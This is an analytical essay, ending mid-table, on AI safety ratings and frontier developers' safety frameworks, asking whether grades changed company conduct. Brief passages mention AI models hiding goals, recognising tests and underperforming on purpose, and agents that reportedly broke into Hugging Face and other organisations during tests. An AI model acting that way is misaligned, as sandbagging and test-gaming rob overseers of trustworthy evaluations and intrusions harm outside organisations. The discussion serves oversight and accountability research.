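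OpenAI may still have been right about o3, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work better than an expert without being much help to a novice in a real laboratory. The complaint is that OpenAI didn't make that argument, so nobody outside the company could assess it. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar point in July 2025, saying that the reasoning that links a test to a risk is "usually absent".

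Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A Google DeepMind score on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. He admits that he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic study. They show how much a score can depend on the method, but not how often companies test badly.

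*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a follow-up on the same blog, reported a change in companies' safety claims. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities but that safeguards kept the models safe. Outsiders therefore had to judge the safeguards as well as the test scores. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters worked, though not a complete argument. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters, and xAI hadn't explained what it meant by "filters".

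Other researchers check whether the reports contain enough information to judge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent system cards with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and recommends more openness where reporting is still limited. This check is easier to apply consistently than Stein-Perlman's reviews, but a company could do well on it by reporting a weak test in full.

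### Raising a score without raising safety

The easiest way to get a better framework score is to write more. A company with no marks for explaining why it leaves out certain risks could add up to five points to its SaferAI score by writing a few good paragraphs, without running a new test or adding a safeguard. Five points is more than a quarter of the median company's score. Writing the explanation may still have some value, since it can expose a bad reason.

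Another way is to set a threshold where it makes no difference. An example is xAI's limit on lying, which is a 50% rate on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch argues that 50% is far too high and that MASK measures the wrong thing. In a typical question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks if the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes is lying to please its employer, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model with secret goals might behave honestly on the test to avoid suspicion.

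A company can also keep a promise that was too modest, and a check of whether it kept the promise would find nothing wrong. Google DeepMind says it protects its model weights to the second level of a scale from RAND, a research institute, as its framework recommends. Stein-Perlman believes the claim but thinks current models need the third level, because criminals could steal the weights and spread them.

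Hiring an auditor can improve a score in the same way. Stelling and colleagues give credit for a commitment to outside audits but can't tell whether the auditor has enough expertise or independence. A company could ask an auditor to check only whether it followed its own procedure, not whether the procedure works. Readers often can't find out which kind of audit was done. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. After xAI edited the Grok 4 card, the card still cited "third-party testing" as evidence that the model was less capable at hacking than a human professional, but readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

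### Ratings as advertising

If a company can raise its score this easily, ratings may help it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A good grade from an independent rater would make that illusion more convincing. The low grades limit this problem, but a company with a C+ can still advertise that it came first.

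Stelling and colleagues answer that a detailed promise exposes a company to liability, and that frameworks exist to create that kind of accountability. Even if a company writes a promise to look good, regulators, journalists and its own staff can hold it to that promise. Anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's limit because xAI had written the limit down and published the result. If the framework had said only that xAI aims to make its models honest, nobody could have shown a violation.

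This answer is convincing only if someone acts on the violation. xAI released the model despite its written limit. California's fines for violating a framework could make such promises more costly to ignore, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fines also give companies a reason to promise less. Raters counter this by giving hedged wording lower marks, so their work may matter more once companies face fines for breaking promises.

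Some evidence from another industry suggests that ratings are useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This supports the claim that scores help people put pressure on companies, but it doesn't show that the pressure works.

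### What people with access could check

An outside auditor could answer many of the questions that public documents leave open. An expert who reviews a developer's risk report, in which the company argues that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, could answer many of them too. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess safety from inside the companies.

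| Question | What the public usually sees | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run every test it promised? | The results it chose to publish | An auditor with the test records |
| Did the tests bring out the model's full abilities? | A score, with little about the method | An embedded evaluator who can repeat them |
| Do the results support the safety claim? | A conclusion, often without the reasoning | A reviewer with the unredacted risk report |
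| Can outsiders steal the weights? | A sentence saying that security is adequate | An auditor who inspects the defences |
| Did staff use the model before the safeguards were ready? | Whatever the company discloses later | An embedded evaluator who is there at the time |

Access would help most with security, where a company has a good reason not to publish details. AI Lab Watch suggested that xAI could let an auditor examine its defences and comment publicly on whether they are adequate, without revealing how they work. Companies would then get credit for how strong their security is rather than for how much they publish about it or how confident they sound.

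The main advantage of an embedded evaluator is timing. Someone who reads documents can discover a broken promise only after the release, as with Grok Code Fast 1. An evaluator inside the company could see the 71.9% result before the release and object in time to delay it. How much this helps depends on the terms. The evaluator would need to be free to choose what to examine and to publish unfavourable findings, and have no financial reason to please the company. Otherwise the company could advertise the arrangement and benefit just as it would from an auditor with a narrow brief.

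Some questions would remain open even with full access. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that current tests of whether models have hidden aims are less reliable than developers suggest in their system cards and risk reports. Models can probably often tell when they are being tested and may be able to underperform on purpose. An auditor can confirm that a company ran such a test properly and reported it honestly, but the result would still mean little if the model recognised the test.

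## Testing whether a low score changed what a developer did

Suppose a rater tells a developer to run a new test, and the developer announces one six months later. The rating may have caused this, but the developer may also have been preparing for a law, keeping up with a rival or reacting to an accident. To credit the rating, an outsider has to show that the rater identified the gap, the developer then closed it, the timing is plausible, and nothing else explains the change better. Ideally, the developer also says that the rating was a reason.

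Few cases meet every condition, so it helps to grade the evidence.

| Grade | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Followed | The company closed a gap after a rater had named it |
| Specific | The change fits particular advice, and the interval is plausible |
| Isolated | No law, deadline, incident or rival explains the change as well |
| Acknowledged | The company says that the rating was a reason |

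A policy change can come too soon after a rating, as well as too late, to be attributed to it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, just after SaferAI's first ratings. A company is unlikely to draft and approve a new policy that quickly, so the ratings probably did not influence the rewrite.

Whether a company acknowledges a rater doesn't settle whether a low score changed what the company did. It may thank the rater out of politeness, or it may stay silent because few companies like to admit that a critic was right.

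A change made after a low score is weaker evidence that the score mattered if the developer was likely to make the change anyway, so a promise made before the rating weakens the case considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company had already promised to publish a framework and had an 80% chance of doing so, which a bad grade would have raised to 90%. Seeing the framework then multiplies the odds that the grade mattered by only 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If the chances had been 10% without the grade and 50% with it, the odds would have risen fivefold.

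### Ratings, updates and other causes since October 2024

| Date | Ratings | What developers did | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | SaferAI, first edition | Anthropic rewrote its policy | Work that began before the rating |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Index, first edition | | |
| February 2025 | | Meta and xAI published their first frameworks | Deadline of the Seoul pledge |
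| April 2025 | | OpenAI rewrote its framework | |
| May 2025 | AI Lab Watch, new scorecard | Anthropic dropped a commitment on insider threats | Release of Claude 4 days later |
| July 2025 | SaferAI and the Index, second editions | | |
| August 2025 | | xAI published its final framework | xAI's own deadline, already missed |
| September 2025 | AI Lab Watch stopped | | California's law on catastrophic AI risks |
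| December 2025 | Index, third edition | | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally | Competition |
| By June 2026 | | Five companies had fuller frameworks; Meta answered the Index's survey and xAI stopped | Legal deadlines in the US and the EU |
| July 2026 | Index, fourth edition; SaferAI update | | Incidents with AI agents |
| September 2026 | | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators | Incidents, an open letter by employees, each other's example |

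Ratings have come out so often that almost any change to a framework comes within months after one. The longest gap between ratings was about seven months, from December 2025 to July 2026. Raters also recommend many changes, and SaferAI alone suggests an improvement to every company on every criterion. So a company that improves its framework for its own reasons will usually do something a rater had recently recommended.

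### The first frameworks from Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, four months after SaferAI had called Meta "very weak" and given xAI a score of zero. But both companies had signed the Seoul pledge before either SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute had rated any developer, and they published around the pledge's deadline.

The other companies that signed at Seoul offer a rough comparison. By the end of 2024, SaferAI and the institute had between them scored seven of the original sixteen signers. Three of the seven already had frameworks. Of the other four, all with low scores, Meta and xAI published one by the end of 2025, while Mistral and Zhipu did not. Five of the nine signers that neither rater had scored had also published one by then. The numbers are tiny, and some of those five may have published before the ratings came out, but there is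 no sign here that a low score made publication more likely.

Meta's framework also didn't address the main reason for its bad grade. According to Fortune (2024), Meta got an F in the first Index largely because it publishes its models' weights, which makes their safeguards trivial to get around. A year later, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights.

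xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, five weeks after it had received 18% from SaferAI and a D in the Index. It had originally promised this update for May. SaferAI later gave the new version 16%. If xAI had rewritten the document to answer SaferAI's criticisms, its score should have risen, although SaferAI had changed some criteria in the meantime.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, four months after the company received a D+. Stein-Perlman, in *AI Lab Watch*, judged the new framework "clearly better" but "totally inadequate", especially for the risk of misaligned models. As in the other cases, the dates show that the change followed the rating, but not whether the rating contributed to it.

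### What companies did with the Index's advice

The Index allows a stricter test because the Future of Life Institute published recommendations for each company in December 2025 and collected new evidence up to June 2026. Four of the recommendations are specific enough to check.

| Request in December 2025 | Companies | Who had done it by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the institute's survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta |
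| Set up and publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None |
| Make thresholds measurable | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | None of the first three; unclear for xAI |

One of the thirteen requests clearly succeeded. Six months is a short time for a company to write a framework, and eight of the requests went to Chinese companies, which may pay less attention to an American institute than to their own regulators. These are weaker excuses for not setting measurable thresholds. That request went to American and British developers, and the Future of Life Institute says the lack of quantitative thresholds has persisted since earlier editions.

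#### The survey

Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies in the December Index that hadn't answered the survey. Meta answered the next survey. No law requires a company to do this, so the case counts as "isolated", and the Index was almost certainly the cause. But this is the least interesting kind of effect, because a company can answer a survey without adding an evaluation or a safeguard, or changing anything else.

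Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, presents participation as evidence of influence. He told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first, and said, "It shows that they care." His description of the long-term trend is fair, but since December 2025 the number of participants has stayed at five, as Meta joined and xAI left, while the number of graded companies has risen from eight to nine.

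xAI had answered the survey for all three previous editions. It hasn't explained its withdrawal in the Index's report, but a company that answers three times and never gets more than a D has little reason to expect that a fourth answer will help. A rating can therefore make a company less cooperative, and raters who count new participants as successes should count departures as failures.

#### Whistleblowing policies

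Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a stronger case. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised to release a public version soon. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with a published policy. The Index and its survey give whistleblowing so much attention that Anthropic almost certainly knew what the institute wanted.

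This matches the rater's request closely enough to count as "specific", but it isn't "isolated", because California had also passed a law in September 2025 protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Anthropic supported that law and may have been preparing to comply with it anyway.

Tegmark gave Kulp a similar example, Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. But Google DeepMind had only described the policy in the survey, and hadn't released it by July 2026. Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the companies' policies.

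#### Meta's climb

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. The two companies it overtook lost points, but Meta's own gain of 0.22 points would have been enough without those losses. The largest part of that gain, about 0.1 points, came from information sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+. One indicator in that domain is whether a company answers the survey.

Meta's grade for risk assessment also rose, from D to D+. In December 2025 the institute had told Meta to improve the "breadth, depth and rigor" of its testing. In July it reported that Meta had conducted more internal and external evaluations, although none covered manipulation. This may be the Index's closest example of a developer running new evaluations after a bad grade.

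The advice was so broad that any additional test would fit it, so this counts only as "followed". Meta had also updated its framework, which commits it to testing, as legal deadlines approached. Six of the survey's questions concern external testing before release, and Meta had just answered them for the first time, so some of the apparent increase could be testing that the reviewers hadn't known about. To settle this, the institute would have to list each new evaluation and the date Meta first ran it.

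### What AI Lab Watch's author said about his influence

Stein-Perlman never claimed that his scorecard had much effect on companies. When he launched it in 2024, a commenter asked whether it was meant to pressure them. He replied that he had originally aimed partly to get attention, but had realised weeks earlier that he was "not on track" to get it. He launched the site mainly to collect feedback on whether to continue and what its goals should be. If few people outside the field saw the scores, the scores are unlikely to have hurt a company's reputation.

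Stein-Perlman's individual complaints may have had more effect. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, he criticised OpenAI for failing to publish the risk scorecard that its framework promised. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model didn't score above "Medium" in any category. He pointed out repeatedly that this left out the score for each category. OpenAI published a system card with the evaluation results and the scorecard five days after one of his posts on the subject. He welcomed it as most of what he had wanted.

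The fix closely matches the complaint, so this case counts as "specific". But OpenAI was also fulfilling its own written promise, senators were questioning it about safety, and the press had reported that it rushed GPT-4o's tests. Five days is also too short for OpenAI to have written a system card from scratch in response to that post, though his earlier complaints could have contributed. The change was in what OpenAI published, which doesn't show that it ran a test it would otherwise have skipped.

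Grok 4 stopped giving instructions for making sarin some time after Stein-Perlman found that it would. xAI may have fixed this because of his criticism, or it may already have been improving its filters. He wrote in a newsletter listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page that xAI hadn't replied to his critique of its framework, so there is no acknowledgement from xAI to help decide between these explanations. xAI could settle the question by publishing when and why it changed the filter.

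Stein-Perlman also tried a friendlier approach. He wrote a list of requests for Anthropic, such as giving outside auditors good access to its models before release, because he thought Anthropic was the developer most likely to listen to him. Someone who appears to work there replied that they had shared the list with colleagues but wouldn't answer it point by point. Stein-Perlman added, two and a half days after posting the list, that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

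This exchange shows how a rater could influence a company without leaving public evidence. A safety researcher at the company may already want the change and use outside criticism to argue for it. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, but he has an interest in saying so and gave no example. An employee's account of such a discussion would be much better evidence.

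### How companies reply to their grades

In their public replies, the companies mostly dispute what the raters measure. Mistral said the Index penalises open models, and Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI had ignored some of its safety work. Neither company said in its reply that it would change anything.

Some companies decline to take part. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers for information, and ten neither supplied it nor received a score. One of the ten said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

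Tegmark would have good reason to publicise any case in which a developer credited the Index with a new evaluation or safeguard. But the examples he gave Kulp and Axios were an increase in survey responses, Google's openness about whistleblowing, and unspecified internal discussions. This suggests that the institute has no such case to cite, though it doesn't prove that the Index has had no effect on testing or safeguards.

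### What happened when a rater invited disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides the best-measured example of AI companies responding to a rater. It scores how much developers disclose about their models, using 100 indicators worth one point each, such as the sources of training data and the amount of water used for training.

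The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), relied on what ten companies had already made public. The researchers showed the companies their scores before release and invited written replies. For the second edition, in May 2024, they kept the 100 indicators but asked companies to report on each one. In 2025 they changed most of the indicators.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
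| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted a report | Not asked | 14 | 7 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is good evidence that the rating changed what companies did. Wan and colleagues say that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each disclosure earned a point, this accounts for about four fifths of the 21-point rise, though the group of companies had also changed. The new information appeared in reports that companies wrote at the researchers' request, and some companies set up internal processes for preparing them. It is hard to find a better explanation than the rating, so this case counts as "isolated".

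For the 2025 edition, the researchers sent each company a draft of its scores and let it respond before finalizing them. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, from about 31 to about 41. The draft and final scores used the same indicators and were only a few months apart. Some of the gain came from companies pointing the researchers to information they had missed, rather than from new disclosure.

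The fall from 58 to 41 is much weaker evidence of a change in what developers did. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 were revisions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The researchers also added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and had to gather the information themselves for the six companies that didn't submit a report.

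Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points although it still submitted a report, and Mistral's fell by 37. Amazon, by contrast, scored 12 in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, so it kept most of its gain despite the stricter indicators. A rater's request can lead companies to keep disclosing information, but some stop once disclosure takes more effort or they no longer see a benefit.

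#### Why more disclosure may not mean more safety

A company can gain points in this index without changing its practices. Several companies raised their scores in 2024 by stating that they didn't use human labour to create training data. In 2025 a company could earn a point for an environmental indicator by saying that it didn't have the figure and naming the cloud provider that did. Such disclosures reasonably count towards a transparency score, but they have no bearing on whether a model is safe.

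Few of the indicators concern testing or safeguards, and companies do badly on those. Wan and colleagues report that only four of the thirteen companies evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

Wang and colleagues found no published information on how eleven of the sixteen companies in their White House study protected model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of thirteen companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led some of them to disclose. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even if the index did prompt a company to disclose its defences, they may have been in place for years. To show an effect on safety, the researchers would need evidence that a company strengthened its defences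 before describing them.

The index may also have influenced developers through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers used the 2023 edition in drafting the European Union's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. If so, a developer that publishes information to comply with the European rules is responding indirectly to the index. The causal test would miss this effect because it treats the law as a rival explanation. A rater claiming credit for the effect has to show which provision came from the rating and that lawmakers wouldn't have included it otherwise.

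### Evidence from rated polluters

Environmental policy provides better evidence that ratings can change conduct. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, a 2010 paper by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, examines several hundred American companies and the environmental ratings of KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, rating many companies for the first time. The paper compares how toxic emissions then changed at companies with poor ratings and at companies with better ratings or none.

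The poorly rated companies improved more. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and companies that had cheap ways to improve.

This design let the researchers compare rated companies with unrated ones to estimate what would have happened without a rating. They could also measure changes in conduct without relying on the rater's own score, because companies have to report toxic emissions to the US government. AI raters, by contrast, cover nearly all the leading developers, which leaves almost nobody to compare them with, and they learn about safety practice mostly from what the developers choose to publish.

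The finding gives some reason to expect that bad grades will influence AI developers, especially where the fix is easy. Answering a survey and publishing a whistleblowing policy are both easy, and they are among the clearest responses to the Index so far. A measurable safeguard standard is harder to adopt because it might force a company to delay a release. The result for regulated industries also suggests that ratings may work better as AI laws take effect, though it will then be harder to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the laws. KLD's ratings went to investors, who could sell their shares, but it is much less clear who would punish an AI company for a bad grade.

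A rater could create its own comparison group. Suppose the institute wrote ten recommendations for each of nine companies and published a random half of the 90. At the next edition, it would have reviewers check all 90 without telling them which ones it had published. If companies had adopted 15 of the 45 published recommendations and five of the 45 unpublished ones, publishing the advice would have caused roughly ten changes. The institute would have to withhold some useful advice for six months, but it could always publish the most urgent recommendations and test only the rest.

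### Pressure from rivals, incidents and the press

Other kinds of pressure have sometimes worked much faster. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI told her, in a response Stein-Perlman quotes, that it was contacting former employees who had signed its standard agreement to release them from this obligation. Piper's report had two advantages over a low grade for governance. She had obtained documents signed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the practice directly affected people OpenAI wanted to keep and recruit.

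OpenAI responded just as quickly to a rival's promise in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. Within days Altman said he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

Both companies were already under pressure. METR had reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July test. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. Employees had also published an open letter. These events may explain why Amodei made the offer and why OpenAI was willing to accept the same terms, so the pledge doesn't show that a rival's example would be enough without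 such pressure. But Altman explicitly presented his commitment as a response to Anthropic's, so the rival's influence counts as "acknowledged". There is no comparable statement crediting any of the safety ratings.

The pledge also shows how easily a rating could get credit for something it didn't cause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a new model internally before its staff used it widely. Two months later, OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could do that work. Someone who knew only about the recommendation and the pledge would find the timing and the match convincing evidence that one led to the other.

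The Index may still have helped by making the lack of independent review a familiar criticism, which would have let OpenAI agree to a remedy that outsiders already understood. But the institute had asked OpenAI for stronger independent audits as early as December 2025, and the company made this pledge only after its agents had attacked another company and its main rival had made a similar pledge.

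## Testing whether frameworks converged on a common minimum

Frameworks can agree in their headings, in their commitments, or in how strong those commitments are. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, both have a passage on protecting model weights and both aim to prevent theft, but Google DeepMind's commitment is much more precise. Google DeepMind recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous ability, while xAI writes only that its standards are "appropriate" and sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing.

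Shared headings are the easiest sign of better safety practice to count but also the weakest, because a company can add a heading without changing anything it does.

### Nine headings

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR checked which of the twelve published frameworks contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
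| Accountability | 12 | |
| Updating the policy over time | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

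Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere has only four.

METR also points out differences that the counts don't show. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but not the chemical or biological weapons that appear in all the others. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Magic, for example, promises to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once its models pass 50% on a coding benchmark.

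METR counts an element as present even when the wording is weak. It credits Nvidia with conditions for halting development because Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though Nvidia doesn't say when a pause would be necessary. As evidence of OpenAI's conditions for halting deployment, METR quotes a passage in which an advisory group can recommend further safeguards but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

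The first edition of METR's comparison, published in August 2024, described elements shared by the three frameworks it covered, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As the comparison has grown to twelve frameworks, the set of elements found in all of them has shrunk to three of nine. Capability thresholds, for instance, were in all three frameworks at first but are now in nine of the twelve.

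### From headings to commitments

SaferAI's scores show how much companies promise under each heading. SaferAI and METR agree on which companies have capability thresholds. For thresholds described in words, Stelling and colleagues gave at least 25% to each of the nine companies that METR lists and 10% to each of the other three. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached 50%.

The timing of tests is a clearer case of frameworks covering a topic without committing to much. METR counts nine frameworks that cover it, including OpenAI's, which lists the kinds of release that call for an assessment. SaferAI rates companies on whether they commit to testing at regular intervals, and seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, scored 10% or less.

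The strongest provision that most companies share is a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. Nine of the twelve scored 50% or more for this, and six of those got 75% because they set out who decides and on what basis. However, a clear procedure can still let a company's chief executive accept almost any risk.

When two companies make the same promise, it may take effect at very different times. Most companies with capability thresholds promise stronger safeguards once a model can give serious help with biological weapons, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

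If a rival had already released a model that lets novices make a known pathogen, a new OpenAI model with the same ability would still exceed OpenAI's threshold, because that threshold compares models with the tools available in 2021. A new Meta model with that ability might not exceed Meta's highest threshold, because the ability would no longer be unique.

The thresholds for automating AI research are even further apart. OpenAI's "High" level starts when a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Amazon has only one threshold, which a model reaches when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Models could be well past OpenAI's threshold for years before any reached Amazon's.

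### The common minimum

In the table below, a provision counts as shared if at least nine of the twelve frameworks have it. The counts come from METR if METR has a matching element, and otherwise from SaferAI. The last column shows the range of SaferAI's scores on the closest criterion or group of criteria.

| Provision | Status | Frameworks | SaferAI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | Shared | 12 | 10% to 40% |
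| Some form of oversight | Shared | 12 | 7% to 49% |
| Updating the framework | Shared | 12 | No close match |
| Security for model weights | Shared | 11 | 0% to 74% |
| Two to four risk domains | Shared | 9 | 10% to 75% |
| Capability thresholds | Shared | 9 | 10% to 50% |
| Go/no-go procedure | Shared | 9 (scoring 50% or more) | 10% to 75% |
| Timing of tests | Shared as a heading | 9 | 0% to 100%, seven at 10% or less |
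| Halting deployment | Shared as a heading | 9 | At most 50%, eight at 25% or less |
| Halting development | Partly shared | 8 | Scored together with deployment |
| Drawing out full abilities | Partly shared | 7 | 0% to 90%, five at 0% |
| Finding unknown risks | Missing | | 0% to 10% |
| A defined risk tolerance | Missing | | 3% to 22% |
| Not suppressing outside evaluators' findings | Missing | 0 | 0% for all |

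The cut-off of nine frameworks is arbitrary. If a provision had to appear in eleven, the common minimum would shrink to safeguards, oversight, updates and weight security.

With the cut-off at nine, a typical framework lists a few known dangers, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It states that some abilities will trigger stronger protection, describes some safeguards and security measures, and explains how the company will decide on a release. It doesn't commit the company to looking for unlisted dangers or specify how much risk is too much.

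SaferAI's peer ceiling is calculated from the best mark any company earned on each criterion. A similar calculation can also estimate the common minimum, using the highest mark that at least nine companies reach on each criterion. For risk identification, the common minimum is about 7%, while the peer ceiling is 47%. A company that did only what most of its peers do would tie for last place there.

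Some provisions are missing more completely than others. Meta defines the outcomes it wants to prevent fairly well in words, but it scores only 22% for risk tolerance because it attaches no probabilities to them and doesn't say how it chose them. Meta is the only company with a substantial plan for spotting new kinds of risk after release. By contrast, no company promises to let outside evaluators publish whatever they find.

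Common practice may be better or worse than these written commitments, though. Z.ai, for example, decided to let outside evaluators publish uncensored results, which it had not promised in a framework.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for what the frameworks have in common. It hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is right for OpenAI, which published its first version three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind had published one by the Seoul summit, eight months after Anthropic's policy.

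Imitation plausibly explains these first frameworks, because the companies wrote them before the Seoul pledge and before any of the current laws on frameworks. But the UK government was already recommending safety practices to developers in 2023, and the idea of a safety framework came from METR, not Anthropic. METR has also advised developers on their policies and offers example drafts, so two frameworks may look alike because both companies had the same adviser. On the scale for judging whether a rating worked, Anthropic's influence on its rivals counts as "followed". The evidence is Anthropic's own account, which is weaker than an acknowledgement from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be.

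The wording of later frameworks is better evidence of borrowing. Anthropic and Magic both describe a threshold for AI research as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective" scaling, though Magic adds the word "compute". OpenAI's and Microsoft's top biological thresholds both include models that help an expert develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat. Naver, like Anthropic, schedules tests by both elapsed time and growth in the model, but uses different numbers. These similarities don't show who copied whom, or whether both copied a third party.

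Anthropic also makes the more important claim that a safeguard, as well as a written framework, spread to other companies. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections for some of its models, including classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It says that some companies have since added similar classifiers against biological weapons, and cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

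OpenAI had a reason to add its filters apart from Anthropic's example. It had already said that its systems were close to helping novices create biological threats, and its own framework required safeguards once they could. Two companies with similar rules and similarly capable models would be likely to add similar filters at about the same time, even if neither influenced the other. Anthropic's example may still have made the choice of filters easier. If OpenAI added them because Anthropic had shown that they were practical, this would be a race to the top in practice as well as in written frameworks.

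Most strong provisions have not spread, which suggests that companies did not mainly copy the best of each other's work. Few have adopted a management risk committee like G42's or a named risk officer like Anthropic's. Companies seem to have borrowed the general design and some of the wording, but left out the parts that would limit their executives.

### What the Seoul pledge explains

The Seoul pledge explains how many frameworks exist better than it explains what they contain. Only three of the sixteen original signers had a framework before Seoul, and all twelve companies that now have one signed the pledge at some point. Several published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge or published a framework.

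The pledge's fixed deadline is a good explanation for why rivals with very different businesses, such as Amazon and xAI, published frameworks at about the same time. This pattern doesn't prove that the pledge caused the frameworks, though, because companies already planning to write one had less reason to refuse to sign.

The pledge also set some of the frameworks' headings, such as thresholds for intolerable risk and conditions for halting development or deployment. Several frameworks lack the halting conditions, which suggests that the pledge did not fix the frameworks' contents. The pledge called for risk thresholds, so Cohere, Naver and Nvidia could in principle have complied without capability thresholds. But SaferAI gave all three only 10% for stating in words how much risk they would accept.

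Companies could meet the deadline by publishing any document called a safety framework, and nobody had the power to reject a weak one. A pledge without a reviewer can therefore lead companies to use the same format more easily than it can get them to meet the same minimum standard.

### What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of this format into legal duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

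METR quotes the main provisions of both.

| Subject | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
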